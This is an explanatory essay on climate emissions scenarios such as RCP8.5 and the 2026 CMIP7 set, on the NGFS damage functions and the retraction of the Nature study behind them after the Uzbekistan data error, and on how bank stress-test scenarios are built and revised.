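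### The case for leaving probabilities out

Climate scientists estimate the range of warming that a given emissions path would cause and how likely each part of that range is, but they do not assign a probability to the path itself.

Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, explain why the newest set of scenarios has no probabilities. They require each scenario to be plausible, meaning that its likelihood is not negligible, but they set no numerical threshold and call plausibility a subjective judgement. Other researchers have published probabilistic projections of emissions, but these depend on choices of method and on judgements that the wider community does not share. Philosophers and planners call this deep uncertainty, in which experts disagree about which model is right as well as about the numbers to put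 into it. For example, nobody has a good way to estimate the price of batteries in 2070, let alone whether the large powers will be cooperating by then.

Emissions also depend on policy, which the scenarios are meant to inform. If a government reads that high emissions are unlikely and does less to cut them, high emissions become more likely. Weather forecasters don't have this problem, because their forecasts don't affect the weather.

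The way the scenarios are built creates a less familiar difficulty for assigning them probabilities. Van Vuuren and colleagues asked the modellers to assume that climate change does no damage to farming, growth or anything else in the economy, because impact researchers will add the damage later and would count it twice if the scenarios already included it. The highest scenario therefore describes an economy that keeps growing and burning fuel as if a much hotter climate had no effect on it. Any probability given to that scenario would apply to a world that everyone involved knows is incomplete.

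### The case for including them

Users have to weigh the scenarios. A port authority deciding how high to build a sea wall can't treat every pathway as merely possible, because a higher wall costs more. If the scenarios come without probabilities, the port's engineers might give each one the same weight. SSP5-8.5 would then get a probability of one in five, because the sixth IPCC report uses five scenarios. In a set of seven, the highest scenario would get one in seven, only because the set was larger. Or the engineers might pick the scenario that other people seem to treat as normal, which for years was RCP8.5.

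Van Vuuren and colleagues also make some judgments about likelihood, though without numbers. They expect readers to consider the highest and lowest scenarios less likely than those in between, and they dropped SSP5-8.5 because they now judge it implausible. Researchers who can judge a scenario too unlikely to keep can presumably say how unlikely the remaining ones are, at least in broad bands.

It is less clear whether people would agree on such bands. Hausfather's *An assessment of current policy scenarios over the 21st century* cites a survey in which 58 percent of the IPCC authors who responded saw at least an even chance of 3 °C of warming by 2100. The published studies it reviews have a central estimate below 3 °C. So experts do hold probabilities, but theirs differ from the ones a reader would take from the literature. At the height of the dispute in 2020, some researchers warned in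 *Nature* that a single set of best-estimate probabilities could give decision-makers a false sense of certainty. This is a strong objection to one precise set of numbers, but a weaker one to a rough statement such as "well under one in ten", which would have been enough to prevent most of the trouble over RCP8.5.

### What RCP8.5 was built for

RCP8.5 came out in 2011 as one of four pathways meant to represent the scenarios in the literature. It assumed no climate policy, high population growth and a fivefold rise in coal use by 2100, partly because people would turn coal into vehicle fuel as oil ran short. Global carbon dioxide emissions roughly tripled in the scenario. It was meant to have a higher forcing than about 90% of the scenarios without climate policy published by then. The median of those scenarios reached a forcing of about 7 watts per square metre and warming of about 4 °C,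 according to Hausfather's assessment.

Modellers choose which scenarios to run, so a scenario's percentile in the published literature is not a reliable estimate of its probability. If it were, RCP8.5 would mark a level that emissions had a one in ten chance of exceeding if governments adopted no climate policy. If the chance of no policy was one half, the combined chance would be 5 percent. Users who called the pathway "business as usual" ignored both probabilities. They treated one possible outcome without climate policy as what would happen without it, and then as what was going to happen.

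In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster blame this partly on poor communication between the energy modellers who write the scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. The mistake was also easier to make in 2011, when clean energy was expensive and global emissions had grown by 30 percent in ten years and coal use by nearly 50 percent. Emissions followed RCP8.5 fairly closely until the early 2010s, and many researchers thought the world was on course for about 4 °C of warming. Some thought the baselines of the time were too optimistic. In 2008 Roger Pielke Jr, later one of RCP8.5's most persistent critics, and two co-authors criticised earlier scenarios for assuming that economies would decarbonise on their own.

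In 2017, Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi published the first detailed critique of RCP8.5's assumptions, examining its projected return to coal. They called a fivefold increase in coal use "exceptionally unlikely" and questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal to supply it.

### The argument of 2020

In *Emissions*, a short article in *Nature*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) asked researchers to "stop using the worst-case scenario for climate warming as the most likely outcome". The scenario was becoming less plausible each year because clean energy was getting cheaper and coal use had levelled off. They thought more realistic baselines would make for better policy, but they did not ask anyone to stop studying high warming.

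Some of the first replies were about how people would use the article. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*, pointed out that Hausfather had recently made a similar argument, that business as usual would probably lead to only 3 °C of warming, and that a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece had used it to dismiss the need for rapid emissions cuts. This political worry is reasonable, but it doesn't affect how likely RCP8.5 is. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was content to drop the phrase "business as usual" and thought the change "just not very substantive". He probably underestimated its importance, because readers who had never opened the scenario's documentation learned from the phrase what kind of scenario it was.

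In August 2020, Christopher Schwalm and co-authors defended RCP8.5 on the grounds that it closely matched the total carbon dioxide emitted between 2005 and 2020. They also found that emissions under current policies would stay near RCP8.5 until the middle of the century. They concluded that the pathway was useful for exploring both average outcomes and risks, and that it would have to be created if it did not exist.

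The problem with this test is that a running total responds slowly when a trend changes. Suppose emissions start at 35 billion tonnes a year. On one path they grow by 2 percent a year for 15 years, and on another they grow at the same rate for eight years and then stay flat. After 15 years, the second path's total is only 4 percent lower, but its emissions in the final year are 13 percent lower and the gap is widening. Real emissions have changed in a similar way. McSweeney and colleagues report that over the past decade they have followed RCP4.5 more closely than RCP8.5.

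If the figures for current policies were right, the defence is stronger for questions that end in 2050 than for questions about 2100. Most of what makes RCP8.5 extreme comes after 2050, when coal use keeps expanding for another half century. Agreement up to 2020 is almost no evidence about whether that will happen.

Another argument for RCP8.5 is that warming may cause soils, forests and thawing ground to release more carbon, so that even modest emissions would produce a high carbon dioxide concentration. In Hausfather's assessment, for example, feedbacks at the upper end of published estimates would raise the concentration under RCP4.5 emissions to that of RCP6.0. This is a good reason to study high concentrations, but it does not make a fivefold rise in coal use more likely.

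### What current policies imply

By 2022 the IPCC had come to largely agree with Hausfather and Peters. It reported that high-end scenarios had become considerably less likely since its previous assessment but could not be ruled out, and that RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 were "only useful as high end, high-risk scenarios".

Hausfather has since assessed about five years of studies that estimate how much the world would warm if governments kept today's policies without adding any. The median estimate is 2.7 °C in 2100, and most central estimates fall between 2.3 and 3 °C. Allowing for uncertainty about emissions and the climate's response widens the range to 1.9–3.7 °C. Emissions in these studies are close to SSP2-4.5 or slightly below it. Hausfather concludes that the studies largely rule out RCP8.5, SSP5-8.5 and even SSP3-7.0 unless governments actively reverse their policies and the trend in technology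 also reverses.

Projected warming under current policies is about 2.8 °C, roughly 1.7 °C less than under RCP8.5. Hausfather, Peters and Forster attribute only about 0.7 °C of that difference to progress in policy and technology. They argue that RCP8.5 was never the expected outcome, so they compare current policies with the average of the published baselines, which is about 3.5 °C. They attribute the remaining 1 °C to having started with an extreme scenario. They acknowledge that nobody can know what would have happened without that progress. *How different are RCP8.5 and RCP4.5 climate change impacts?*, an essay by a participant in the debate, treats the retirement of RCP8.5 as science correcting itself, but argues that it took too long and that some people now wrongly name climate policy as the main reason the pathway is implausible. The 0.7 °C estimate gives the second criticism some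 support, although policy and technology are hard to separate, since German and Japanese subsidies helped make solar panels cheap.

### The new scenario set

Van Vuuren and colleagues published the final design in April 2026, after three rounds of review, and the emissions data followed on 1 September. The design sets out seven scenarios for the seventh phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP7), in which climate modelling groups run the same experiments. The next IPCC assessment will draw on the results. Hausfather calculated the warming figures below by running the emissions through a simple climate model (*The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, 2026). The full climate models may produce somewhat different figures.

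| Scenario | What happens | Carbon dioxide emitted 2024–2100, billion tonnes | Warming in 2100, with 5–95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policy and clean energy slows | 3,820 | 3.3 °C (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-Low | Like High until mid-century, then net zero carbon dioxide by 2100 | 2,570 | 2.8 °C (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2,810 | 2.9 °C (2.2–3.9) |
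| Medium-to-Low | Like Medium until 2040, then net zero carbon dioxide by 2100 | 1,760 | 2.3 °C (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | Warming likely stays below 2 °C | 670 | 1.8 °C (1.3–2.7) |
| Very Low | Warming ends the century near 1.5 °C, with as little overshoot as plausible | 310 | 1.6 °C (1.1–2.5) |
| Low-to-Negative | Later cuts and a larger overshoot, then large-scale carbon removal | 380 | 1.7 °C (1.2–2.5) |

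The top of the range is now much lower. Emissions in SSP5-8.5 totalled about 7,600 billion tonnes over the same years, twice as much as in High, and warming reached about 4.6 °C in the same simple model. Van Vuuren and colleagues call emissions on that scale implausible because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and the recent trend in emissions. The bottom of the range is slightly higher because the old lowest pathway had emissions falling quickly from 2020, which did not happen.

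The High scenario is meant to be as high as plausible. It is based on SSP3, a world of rival nations, because SSP3 and SSP5 led to similar emissions and people in SSP3 would find it harder to adapt. Clean energy stops getting cheaper, perhaps because countries restrict trade in the minerals it needs. Fossil fuel use in the scenario is considerably greater than today's known reserves that are profitable to extract, though less than the total that geologists think exists. Critics of RCP8.5 emphasized a similar gap for coal, so the new upper end may attract the same objection. Pielke (2026) has already raised the question in *Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?*, starting from Jesse Ausubel's 1995 finding that the amount of carbon in each unit of the world's energy had been falling since 1900, long before climate policy.

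The set also drops no-policy baselines such as RCP8.5. Every scenario now starts from the policies in force and assumes that governments keep, strengthen or abandon them. Earlier climate models all used the same carbon dioxide concentrations, but most will now start from emissions and calculate how much the land and oceans absorb. The range of warming for each scenario should therefore reflect more of the real uncertainty.

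High warming remains possible with lower emissions. Hausfather's explainer puts the chance of reaching 4 °C by 2100 at about 3 percent in the Medium scenario, and the 5–95 percent range for High goes up to 4.4 °C. Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* adds that warming under High continues after 2100 and by about 2150 reaches the level once projected for 2100. A study of how crops respond to 4 °C of warming is therefore still worth reading even if it used RCP8.5, though its estimates of when and how likely the world is to reach that temperature are outdated.

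### RCP8.5 in American politics

The White House's May 2025 executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, listed RCP8.5 among its examples of how the previous administration had misused science. It criticized federal agencies for using the pathway to assess the effects of climate change in a "higher" warming scenario. It described RCP8.5 as a worst case that assumed the world would burn more coal than it could recover, and said scientists had warned against presenting it as a likely outcome.

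The description of the coal assumption follows published criticism, and the scientists' warning is real. But the evidence offered does not support the accusation of misuse. An agency that labels RCP8.5 "higher" warming is using it as a high case, as intended. To show misuse, the White House would have needed an example of an agency presenting the pathway as the expected future. Pielke (2025), in *What is a “Worst Case” Climate Scenario?*, called the pathway implausibly extreme but judged that the order's account of it fell short of the gold standard, perhaps by a wide margin.

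The order also requires agencies to be transparent about assumptions and likelihood, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *President Signs EO to Restore Gold Standard for Science*. The rule is sensible but awkward to apply to scenarios published without likelihoods, because an agency would have to produce its own.

In May 2026, a few weeks after the new design appeared, President Trump posted that the United Nations' "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its RCP8.5 projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" McSweeney and colleagues rebutted the post. The IPCC, which he presumably meant, had made no such statement. It did not design the new set either, and Van Vuuren told them that the scenario team had treated its input like any other review comment. Events also cannot prove a scenario wrong in the way they can a forecast. Van Vuuren described RCP8.5 as a "low-probability, high-risk scenario" that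 had never been a likely outcome. Chris Smith, another of the design's authors, said that it had not been implausible in 2010 but had since become implausible. The two statements are compatible, since a scenario can be plausible and still unlikely, but a reader who had heard RCP8.5 called business as usual for ten years might understandably take them as excuses.

### Testing limits and setting expectations

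Suppose a city is considering a flood barrier that costs $1 billion. Without the barrier, floods would cost it $4 billion on a very high emissions path and $0.6 billion on a middling one. If the city treats the high path as certain, the barrier saves four times its price. If it gives the high path a probability of 5 percent, the expected damage is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.6, or $0.77 billion, and the barrier no longer pays for itself on average. The $4 billion figure is still the right one for judging whether the city could survive the bad case without going bankrupt. If it could not, it might want the barrier anyway, as insurance.

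RCP8.5 was a reasonable choice for the bankruptcy question and a bad one for the savings question, though its numbers were the same in both. How people used it depended mostly on its label. The official label was a level of forcing, which meant nothing to outsiders, so people called it "business as usual" instead. The Federal Reserve's scenarios have no probabilities either, but few people would mistake one called "severely adverse" for the expected path of the economy.

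A high case also has to be replaced when it stops being plausible. bne IntelliNews (2026) reported in September that banks and insurers had been running stress cases built on coal-led growth and costly renewables, a future that the modellers no longer consider plausible. The change probably matters less to banks that use the NGFS scenarios, which by 2024 already went no higher than 3.0 °C. A bank that still wants to test itself against 4 °C can assume that the climate responds more strongly than expected to ordinary emissions, and state that assumption when it describes the test.

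Van Vuuren and colleagues have tried to prevent a repeat by naming the new scenarios after their emissions. They state that High is not business as usual and that nobody should consider Medium the most likely outcome. Medium is the scenario most likely to be misread, because a middle scenario based on current policy looks very much like a forecast. Hausfather warned against reading it as one in his explainer of 1 September, but three weeks later he and the journalist David Wallace-Wells wrote in the *New York Times* of "a new round of forecasts" from climate science. Pielke (2026) replied the next day in *Fool Us Once* that there were no new forecasts, and that the problems with RCP8.5 had also begun with early mistakes that nobody corrected.

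## How a scenario becomes a loss figure

Turning a temperature path into a financial loss first requires an estimate of how much output an economy loses at each level of warming, and these estimates vary widely. In some models, 3 °C of warming reduces output by only 2 percent, according to Altiorem's *Recalibrating climate risk*, which summarizes a report arguing that such models badly understate the danger. In November 2024 the NGFS published a Current Policies scenario that also reaches about 3 °C, but only at the end of the century. Its estimated loss is already 15 percent in 2050.

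That figure depended on a loss model that the NGFS had just adopted from a paper in *Nature*. Its authors retracted the paper in December 2025, which left everyone who relied on the new damage figures with the same problem at once.

### Damage functions

A damage function can be very simple. One common form has a single constant:

D = a × T²

In the formula D = aT², T is the warming since pre-industrial times in °C, and D is the percentage of output lost. Squaring T means each extra degree reduces output by more than the one before. Carbon Tracker's *NGFS scenarios and the damage done* cites an average loss of 4.2 percent at 4 °C across papers that Britain's budget watchdog reviewed. Fitting the curve to that point gives a = 4.2 ÷ 16, or about 0.26. The loss is then about 1 percent at 2 °C and 2.4 percent at 3 °C, so at 3 °C an economy that would otherwise have produced $100 trillion produces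 $97.6 trillion.

How long the damage lasts can matter more than its initial size, and the formula does not determine it. Suppose an economy grows by 2 percent a year and its climate then becomes permanently hotter. If the heat affects only the level of output, the economy loses 1 percent once and then grows at 2 percent again. After 25 years, its output is still 1 percent lower than it would have been. If the heat affects growth, the economy grows by 1 percent a year instead of 2. After 25 years, its output is 22 percent lower, and the gap is still widening. In an intermediate case, where growth slows by a point for ten years and then recovers, output ends up about 9 percent lower.

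The first-year loss is about 1 percent in all three cases, so economists need long records to tell them apart. According to World Commerce Review's *Measuring economic losses caused by climate change*, a well-known 2015 study projected far more damage than a 2020 study by Matthias Kalkuhl and Leonie Wenz because the earlier study found effects on growth, while the later one assumed only an immediate effect on the level of output. Ju, Anz and colleagues (2025) call the persistence of damage "an unresolved question" in *Note on key assumptions of NGFS long-term scenarios Phase V*, which they wrote for the NGFS. Their institutes help to build the NGFS scenarios.

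Economists usually estimate these effects from past data, by comparing changes in a place's growth with changes in its weather. Ju and colleagues note that this approach misses extremes worse than any in the record, sea-level rise, harm that does not show up in GDP, and people's future efforts to adapt. Leaving out adaptation makes the estimates too high, while the other omissions generally make them too low.

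Two published loss figures may measure different things. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) runs several damage functions through one model to make them comparable. It had to leave out all damage before 2020 because the model starts in that year. One of the original studies also measured losses against a continuation of the warming trend since 1960, while the others measured them against a world with no further warming.

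### The new function of 2024

The NGFS took the damage function for Phase V, the fifth vintage of its scenarios, from *The economic commitment of climate change*, which Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz published in *Nature* in April 2024. All three worked at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), one of the institutes that build the NGFS scenarios.

The previous function came from Kalkuhl and Wenz's 2020 study and used only average temperature. The new function added temperature variability, yearly rainfall, the number of wet days and extreme daily rain. It also let a climate shock reduce growth for up to ten years, much like the in-between case above. The NGFS (2024) attributed most of the increase in losses to this lasting effect.

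With the new function, the estimated loss of world output in 2050 rose from 2 to 7 percent in Net Zero 2050 and from 5 to 15 percent in Current Policies. The new estimate for a world that cuts its emissions to net zero by 2050 was therefore higher than the old estimate for a world without new climate policies. A bank that assumed its loan losses rise in proportion to lost output would have tripled its loss estimate for Current Policies, even if its loans had not changed.

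These percentages measure each scenario's loss against a hypothetical world without climate change. Ju and colleagues put world output in 2050, before any damage, at $281 trillion. A 15 percent loss would be $42 trillion, and output would still be more than twice the $112 trillion of 2015.

The increase would have been even larger if the NGFS had kept its other settings. According to World Commerce Review's *Understanding the economic losses from climate change*, earlier vintages deliberately used a pessimistic damage estimate, the 95th percentile. The NGFS explained that the old function was more likely to understate losses. It switched to the median with the new function, and acknowledged that it had not applied the pessimistic settings consistently across scenarios. In *Questionable Climate Scenarios for Central Bankers*, Pielke had already puzzled over a sharp rise in losses between two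 earlier vintages that both relied on the same 2020 paper. One clear change between them was that the NGFS had replaced a median estimate with an extreme one.

### The Uzbekistan error

The new function worried some readers from the start because it produced losses about three times as high as those in similar studies. One of the paper's anonymous reviewers found the explanation fairly convincing but wrote, "I have a hard time in believing the results". The reviewer approved the paper after an exchange with its authors.

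In August 2025 *Nature* published a critique by Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang, who had repeated the analysis, leaving out a different country each time. According to the Daily Herald's *This climate study made a big error*, leaving out any country except Uzbekistan changed the result only slightly. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss fell from 62 to 23 percent for 2100 under high emissions, and from 19 to 6 percent for 2050. Bearpark and his colleagues wrote that the estimate without Uzbekistan "aligns closely with previous literature" (quoted in Retraction Watch, 2025).

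In the paper's data, Uzbekistan's output fell by almost 90 percent in 2000, and in 2010 it rose by more than 90 percent in some regions. The World Bank's figures for the past 40 years range from a fall of 0.2 percent to growth of 7.7 percent.

Hsiang said it was not intuitive that one small country could matter so much in such a large dataset. It helps to know that statistical models are usually fitted by choosing the line with the smallest total squared error. If the line misses an ordinary year by 3 percentage points, that year adds 9 to the total. If it misses a false collapse by 90 points, that year adds 8,100, or 900 times as much. A few such years can shift the whole line towards them, particularly if the weather was unusual at the time.

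PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) attributes the error for 1995–1999 to a currency conversion. The source gave output in dollars adjusted for purchasing power, which is how much money buys locally, but the data had been converted into local currency at the market exchange rate. Suppose a dollar trades for 100 units of the local currency, but 20 units buy in Uzbekistan what a dollar buys in America. Output of $2,000 in adjusted dollars is then worth 40,000 units, but the market rate turns it into 200,000. When the series switches to correct national figures, output appears to fall by 80 percent.

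A routine check could probably have caught this. *Uncertain impacts on economic growth when stabilizing global temperatures*, an earlier study based on national data, searched automatically for years that did not fit the model. It flagged 81, when chance alone would have produced about seven, and lists measurement errors and the collapse of the Soviet Union as suspected causes. It also found little evidence that temperature or rainfall swings within a year affect growth, which is some evidence against one of the additions in the 2024 function. However, national averages may hide local weather, which is why Kotz and his co-authors used regional data.

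### The understated uncertainty

A second critique, by Christof Schötz, appeared a week later. Schötz worked at the Technical University of Munich and at PIK, the authors' institute. He argued that the paper greatly understated its uncertainty because it did not properly account for similarities between regions. He found that the results were not statistically significant after he corrected for this.

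Neighbouring regions often share the same weather and recessions, so they do not provide independent evidence. If every pair of n regions has a correlation of ρ, the regions provide about as much information about their average as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent regions would. With 20 regions and a correlation of 0.5, that is 20 ÷ 10.5, or about two. Treating all 20 as independent makes the margin of error about three times too small.

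A statistically insignificant result means that the data cannot rule out zero damage with the usual confidence, not that the damage is zero. Pielke (2025), in *Too Big to Fail*, points out that correcting the Uzbek data also leaves the estimates statistically indistinguishable from zero, and calls the paper and its use by the NGFS "fatally flawed". It is fair to criticise how much weight the NGFS put on one paper, but EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* notes that independent estimates made without the Uzbek data agree that warming reduces output, and roughly agree on the scale.

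### The authors' revision and the retraction

The authors broadly accepted both critiques and posted a revised analysis in August 2025. They corrected the Uzbek data and removed growth rates calculated across a switch between data sources. They also added a control for economic trends unrelated to climate, and widened their margins of error to allow for similarities between regions within 500 kilometres of each other. The central estimate for mid-century fell only slightly, from 18.8 to 17.4 percent, while the likely range widened from 11–29 percent to 6–31 percent.

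It is hard to tell from this how much the data error mattered. Bearpark and his colleagues removed Uzbekistan and kept the method. The authors corrected Uzbekistan's data but also changed the method, and PIK reports only the combined effect on the central estimate. Hsiang accused them of changing the experiment to get the answer they wanted. PIK replies that every change responded to a point the critics had raised. It also says that leaving out Uzbekistan now gives a result within the main uncertainty range, but this is weak reassurance because the range has become so wide that even the critics' figure of 6 percent would be at its edge.

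Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision had not resolved his objection either. Distant regions can rise and fall together because they belong to the same economic zone, and a limit of 500 kilometres misses those links. The authors replied that the correlations faded with distance. Their new range excludes zero, but if "likely" is used in the IPCC's sense of about two chances in three, a standard 95 percent range would be much wider and might well include zero.

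*Nature* considered the changes too substantial for a correction, so the authors agreed to retract the paper on 3 December 2025. They planned to submit the new version for peer review, according to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025). No journal appears to have published it by late 2026.

### What the NGFS told its users

After the first critiques, the NGFS posted a notice on its website saying that the authors had revised their analysis "with limited impacts on results" and that the new version still needed peer review. The critics disputed the authors' conclusion that the impacts were limited. In its statement on the day of the retraction, the NGFS (2025) left out that reassurance, described the two critiques, and asked users to keep the retraction in mind when using the fifth vintage.

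Only part of the vintage was affected, because the modellers had kept the damage function separate from most of the rest.

| Result in the fifth vintage | Affected by the retraction? |
|---|---|
| Economic losses from physical damage, alone or combined with transition costs | Yes |
| Country figures for GDP damage calculated from the function | Yes |
| The one set of model runs in which damage feeds back into energy and emissions | Yes |
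| Emissions, energy use and other results based only on the transition | No |
| Losses from droughts, heatwaves, cyclones and floods modelled separately | No, carried over from the fourth vintage |
| The Climate Impact Explorer, an online tool that shows physical effects by place | No |

The NGFS's separate short-term scenarios also used other methods. A bank could therefore continue as before if it was studying how a carbon price would affect its loans to steelmakers, but not if it was studying how a hotter world would affect its whole loan book.

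The NGFS promised a new method for its next vintage, due at the end of 2026, and set up an independent scientific advisory committee. In late October 2026 its publications page listed no new long-term vintage. For most of a year, users who needed economic losses from physical damage have therefore had to choose between figures based on a retracted paper, an older vintage and their own estimate. The NGFS still uses its older estimates of extreme weather. An exercise it published in July 2026 alternates El Niño and La Niña years, with floods, droughts, heatwaves and cyclones hitting different continents, and takes the size of these shocks from the fourth vintage (NGFS, 2026).

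It is less clear how much the faulty figures affected supervision. AFP's *Major climate GDP study under review after facing challenge* reports that the paper informed policy at the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the US government. But Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios* lists supervisory exercises by the Bank of England, the European Central Bank, the Bank of Japan and others, all of which used the second, third or fourth vintage. Supervisors that were slow to adopt new vintages were therefore safer in this case, though only by luck.

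### Too high and too low

Critics disagree about whether the NGFS damage estimates are too high or too low. Pielke and the first critique argue that the 2024 figures were far too high because of bad data. Carbon Tracker and the report that Altiorem summarises argue that standard damage functions give figures that are too low. Carbon Tracker objects that a smooth curve such as a × T² leaves out tipping points, at which part of the climate system changes abruptly and perhaps irreversibly. If an ice sheet started to collapse, for example, the damage would no longer follow the curve.

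The NGFS accepts much of this second criticism. It says its scenarios omit tipping points, migration and simultaneous crises, among other things, and warns that the real damage could be worse. Its separate estimates of extreme weather are also incomplete. Ju and colleagues explain that the cyclone estimates cover wind damage but not damage from heavy rain, and that the flood estimates cover only river flooding.

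Both complaints can be right, because a damage function can overstate the effects it measures and leave out others. The omissions don't justify keeping a faulty estimate, since nobody knows whether the two errors are the same size, and they would not cancel out in every country. Loss estimates for a bank with loans in inland farming regions would be wrong in different ways from those for a bank with coastal mortgages.

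One alternative is to add up the damage from separate causes. *New damage curves and multi-model analysis suggest lower optimal temperature* builds its damage functions from models of physical impacts and puts the global loss by 2100 at 10 to 12 percent of output in its baseline, and about 2 percent if warming stays well below 2 °C, without counting tipping points. OECD's *Measuring the macroeconomic cost of climate change from the ground up* (2026) models four hazards separately. Heat makes workers less productive, floods destroy firms' capital, changing conditions affect harvests, and rising seas take away land. The model then traces how losses in one industry or country spread to others through trade, prices and migration. A user can see which hazard causes a loss and correct that part alone, which a function fitted to total output doesn't allow. But the sum is still too low if an important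 cause is missing.

Another option is to use several damage functions side by side. The Regulatory Review's *Economists Still Agree on Climate Change* (2026) argues that banks should refer to a broad pool of projections instead of a single study, because common methods have different gaps. One leaves out deaths from climate change and sea-level rise, while another leaves out deaths from wildfire smoke and the effects on growth. A pool would not have prevented the Uzbek error, but users would have seen at once that the new function gave much higher losses than the others. A pool offers less protection if its members share the same data or gaps, and tipping points are very often left out.

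### The same recession with new models

The American bank test also depends heavily on its loss models. Barr estimated that, for the same recession and the same loans, the models proposed in 2025 would add one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion, to the capital the banks appear to have left at the end of the test.

One change Barr criticises is that the mortgage model no longer lets losses vary by region, which can reduce projected losses considerably. Suppose every borrower owes 80 percent of a home's value, so the bank loses money on a default only if the price falls by more than 20 percent. If prices fall by 30 percent everywhere, the bank's loss on a defaulted loan is 10 percent of the home's original value. If they fall by 50 percent in half the country and 10 percent in the other half, the national average is still 30 percent, but the bank loses 30 percent in the first half and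 nothing in the second, for an average loss of 15 percent. A model that uses only the national average would miss a third of that loss.

Barr also lists a less cautious method for estimating how often companies default, and weaker assumptions about how much a trading bank loses when a counterparty fails. In the models, banks can also adjust their trading positions sooner in a crisis. The models still leave out an accounting standard that already requires banks to set aside money for expected losses as soon as they make a loan.

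The offset that the Board expected from its new revenue model may hold across the industry as a whole. But Barr points out that the Board compared the effects on capital only with the 2024 and 2025 tests, so the claim depends on two years of scenarios and balance sheets. The effects can also differ widely between banks. A lender whose projected loan losses fall might gain a good deal, while a bank that earns most of its income from fees might lose from the new revenue model.

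Barr argues for cautious models much as the NGFS used to argue for using the 95th percentile. His margin is for contagion between banks, and the NGFS's was for damage that its damage function left out. Each margin is a judgement about something the model does not measure, and its size is hard to defend. If supervisors build the margin into many small modelling choices, outsiders can't easily tell how large it is, and a later revision can remove it one choice at a time. A separate margin, added openly at the end, would be easier to check and debate.

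## How often scenarios are revised, and what happens when they are not

Scenarios and loss models go out of date as bank lending and government policies change. Institutions replace them at very different rates. A large American bank is tested against a new hypothetical recession every year, while climate researchers have replaced their shared scenarios only four times since 1992.

| System | Releases | Time between releases | What mainly limits the pace |
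|---|---|---|---|
| US test | Every year since 2011 | 1 year | Staff time and, since 2025, public comment |
| EU-wide test | 2011, 2014, 2016, 2018, 2021, 2023, 2025 | 2 years, sometimes 3 | Each bank runs its own models and supervisors check the results |
| Bank of England test | Since 2014, yearly at first and every other year from 2025 | Now 2 years | The banks and the Bank of England both estimate the losses |
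| NGFS scenarios | June 2020, June 2021, September 2022, November 2023, November 2024 | 12 to 15 months, then about 2 years | The work of several research institutes and, since 2025, the search for a new damage function |
| Climate research scenarios | 1992, 2000, 2011 (RCPs), 2017 (SSPs), 2026 | 6 to 11 years | Climate modellers and then impact researchers have to finish their work with each set |

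### What sets the pace

American law requires a yearly test for banking groups with at least $250 billion in assets. According to the Federal Reserve, groups with between $100 billion and $250 billion generally take part every other year, which largely explains why fewer groups took part in 2025 than in 2026. A yearly test is feasible because the Federal Reserve runs the loss models itself and needs only data from the banks. In *Statement on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Federal Reserve governor Cook (2026) emphasises that yearly testing also lets supervisors raise a weakness with a bank well before it threatens the financial system.

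The European test takes more work because each bank runs its own models and then defends the results to a supervisor. Doing this every year would leave little time to act on one round's results before the next round began.

Climate scenarios take longest to revise because groups of researchers depend on one another's work. Climate modellers wait for the emissions paths, and researchers who study crops or disease wait for the climate runs. Consultation adds more time. If a new set came out every two years, each group's inputs would be obsolete before it had finished using them.

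Users also want results they can compare over time. Two studies of maize yields published ten years apart are easier to compare if they use the same emissions pathway; otherwise, their results may differ only because they assume different emissions. Frequent revision causes the same problem in finance. A bank that reported its climate risk with the NGFS's 2023 scenarios and again with the 2024 ones would have shown a steep rise in losses, mostly because of the new damage function. An issuer can reduce this problem by running the old and new versions side by side for one round, though this adds work.

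Scenarios can be released often without changing much. The Federal Reserve publishes new numbers every year, but it adopted its written framework for designing scenarios in 2013, updated it in 2019 and proposed the next large revision in 2025, so the framework has changed about as often as the climate research scenarios. A regulator can also update a test's data constantly and never revise the model, as happened with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

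A crisis can make even a recent scenario obsolete. European authorities issued a scenario in January 2020 for that year's EU-wide stress test, then postponed the test to 2021 because of the pandemic and wrote a new one. The Federal Reserve published two additional recession scenarios in September 2020 and the banks' results in December. It could move that fast because it did not have to consult anyone on the scenarios.

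### How old versions stay in use

Old American bank stress scenarios drop out of use quickly because the Federal Reserve decides which one applies each year. Nobody has that authority over climate scenarios. When a new set comes out, the old one stays online, and researchers who have built data and models around it have good reasons to keep using it. The British government's main climate projections, UKCP18, came out in November 2018, a year after the SSPs, but still used the older RCPs. The detailed regional projections in that release covered only RCP8.5.

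The British team used the old pathways because climate modellers had not yet run the new scenarios, and waiting for them would have taken several years. But this left engineers and planners who relied on the projections working with a pathway from 2011, and they may keep using the calculations they based on it for years more. A shared scenario can easily influence decisions ten years after a new one replaces it.

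The delay also means that some of the years an old scenario projects have already passed. The climate model runs based on the SSPs switch from historical data to projections in 2015, so a study published in 2026 that uses them treats more than ten years of known emissions as a projection. The error is small for questions about 2100 under a middling pathway, but larger for the lowest pathway, in which emissions fall quickly from 2020.

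Banks and supervisors also keep using old scenarios, as the coal-heavy stress cases still in use in 2026 show. An old version is sometimes better, as it was after the retraction of the paper behind the fifth NGFS vintage's damage function. A user may deliberately keep an old version for that reason, but many others probably just haven't checked for a newer one. Issuers could give each release a date after which users should justify keeping it.

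### The stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

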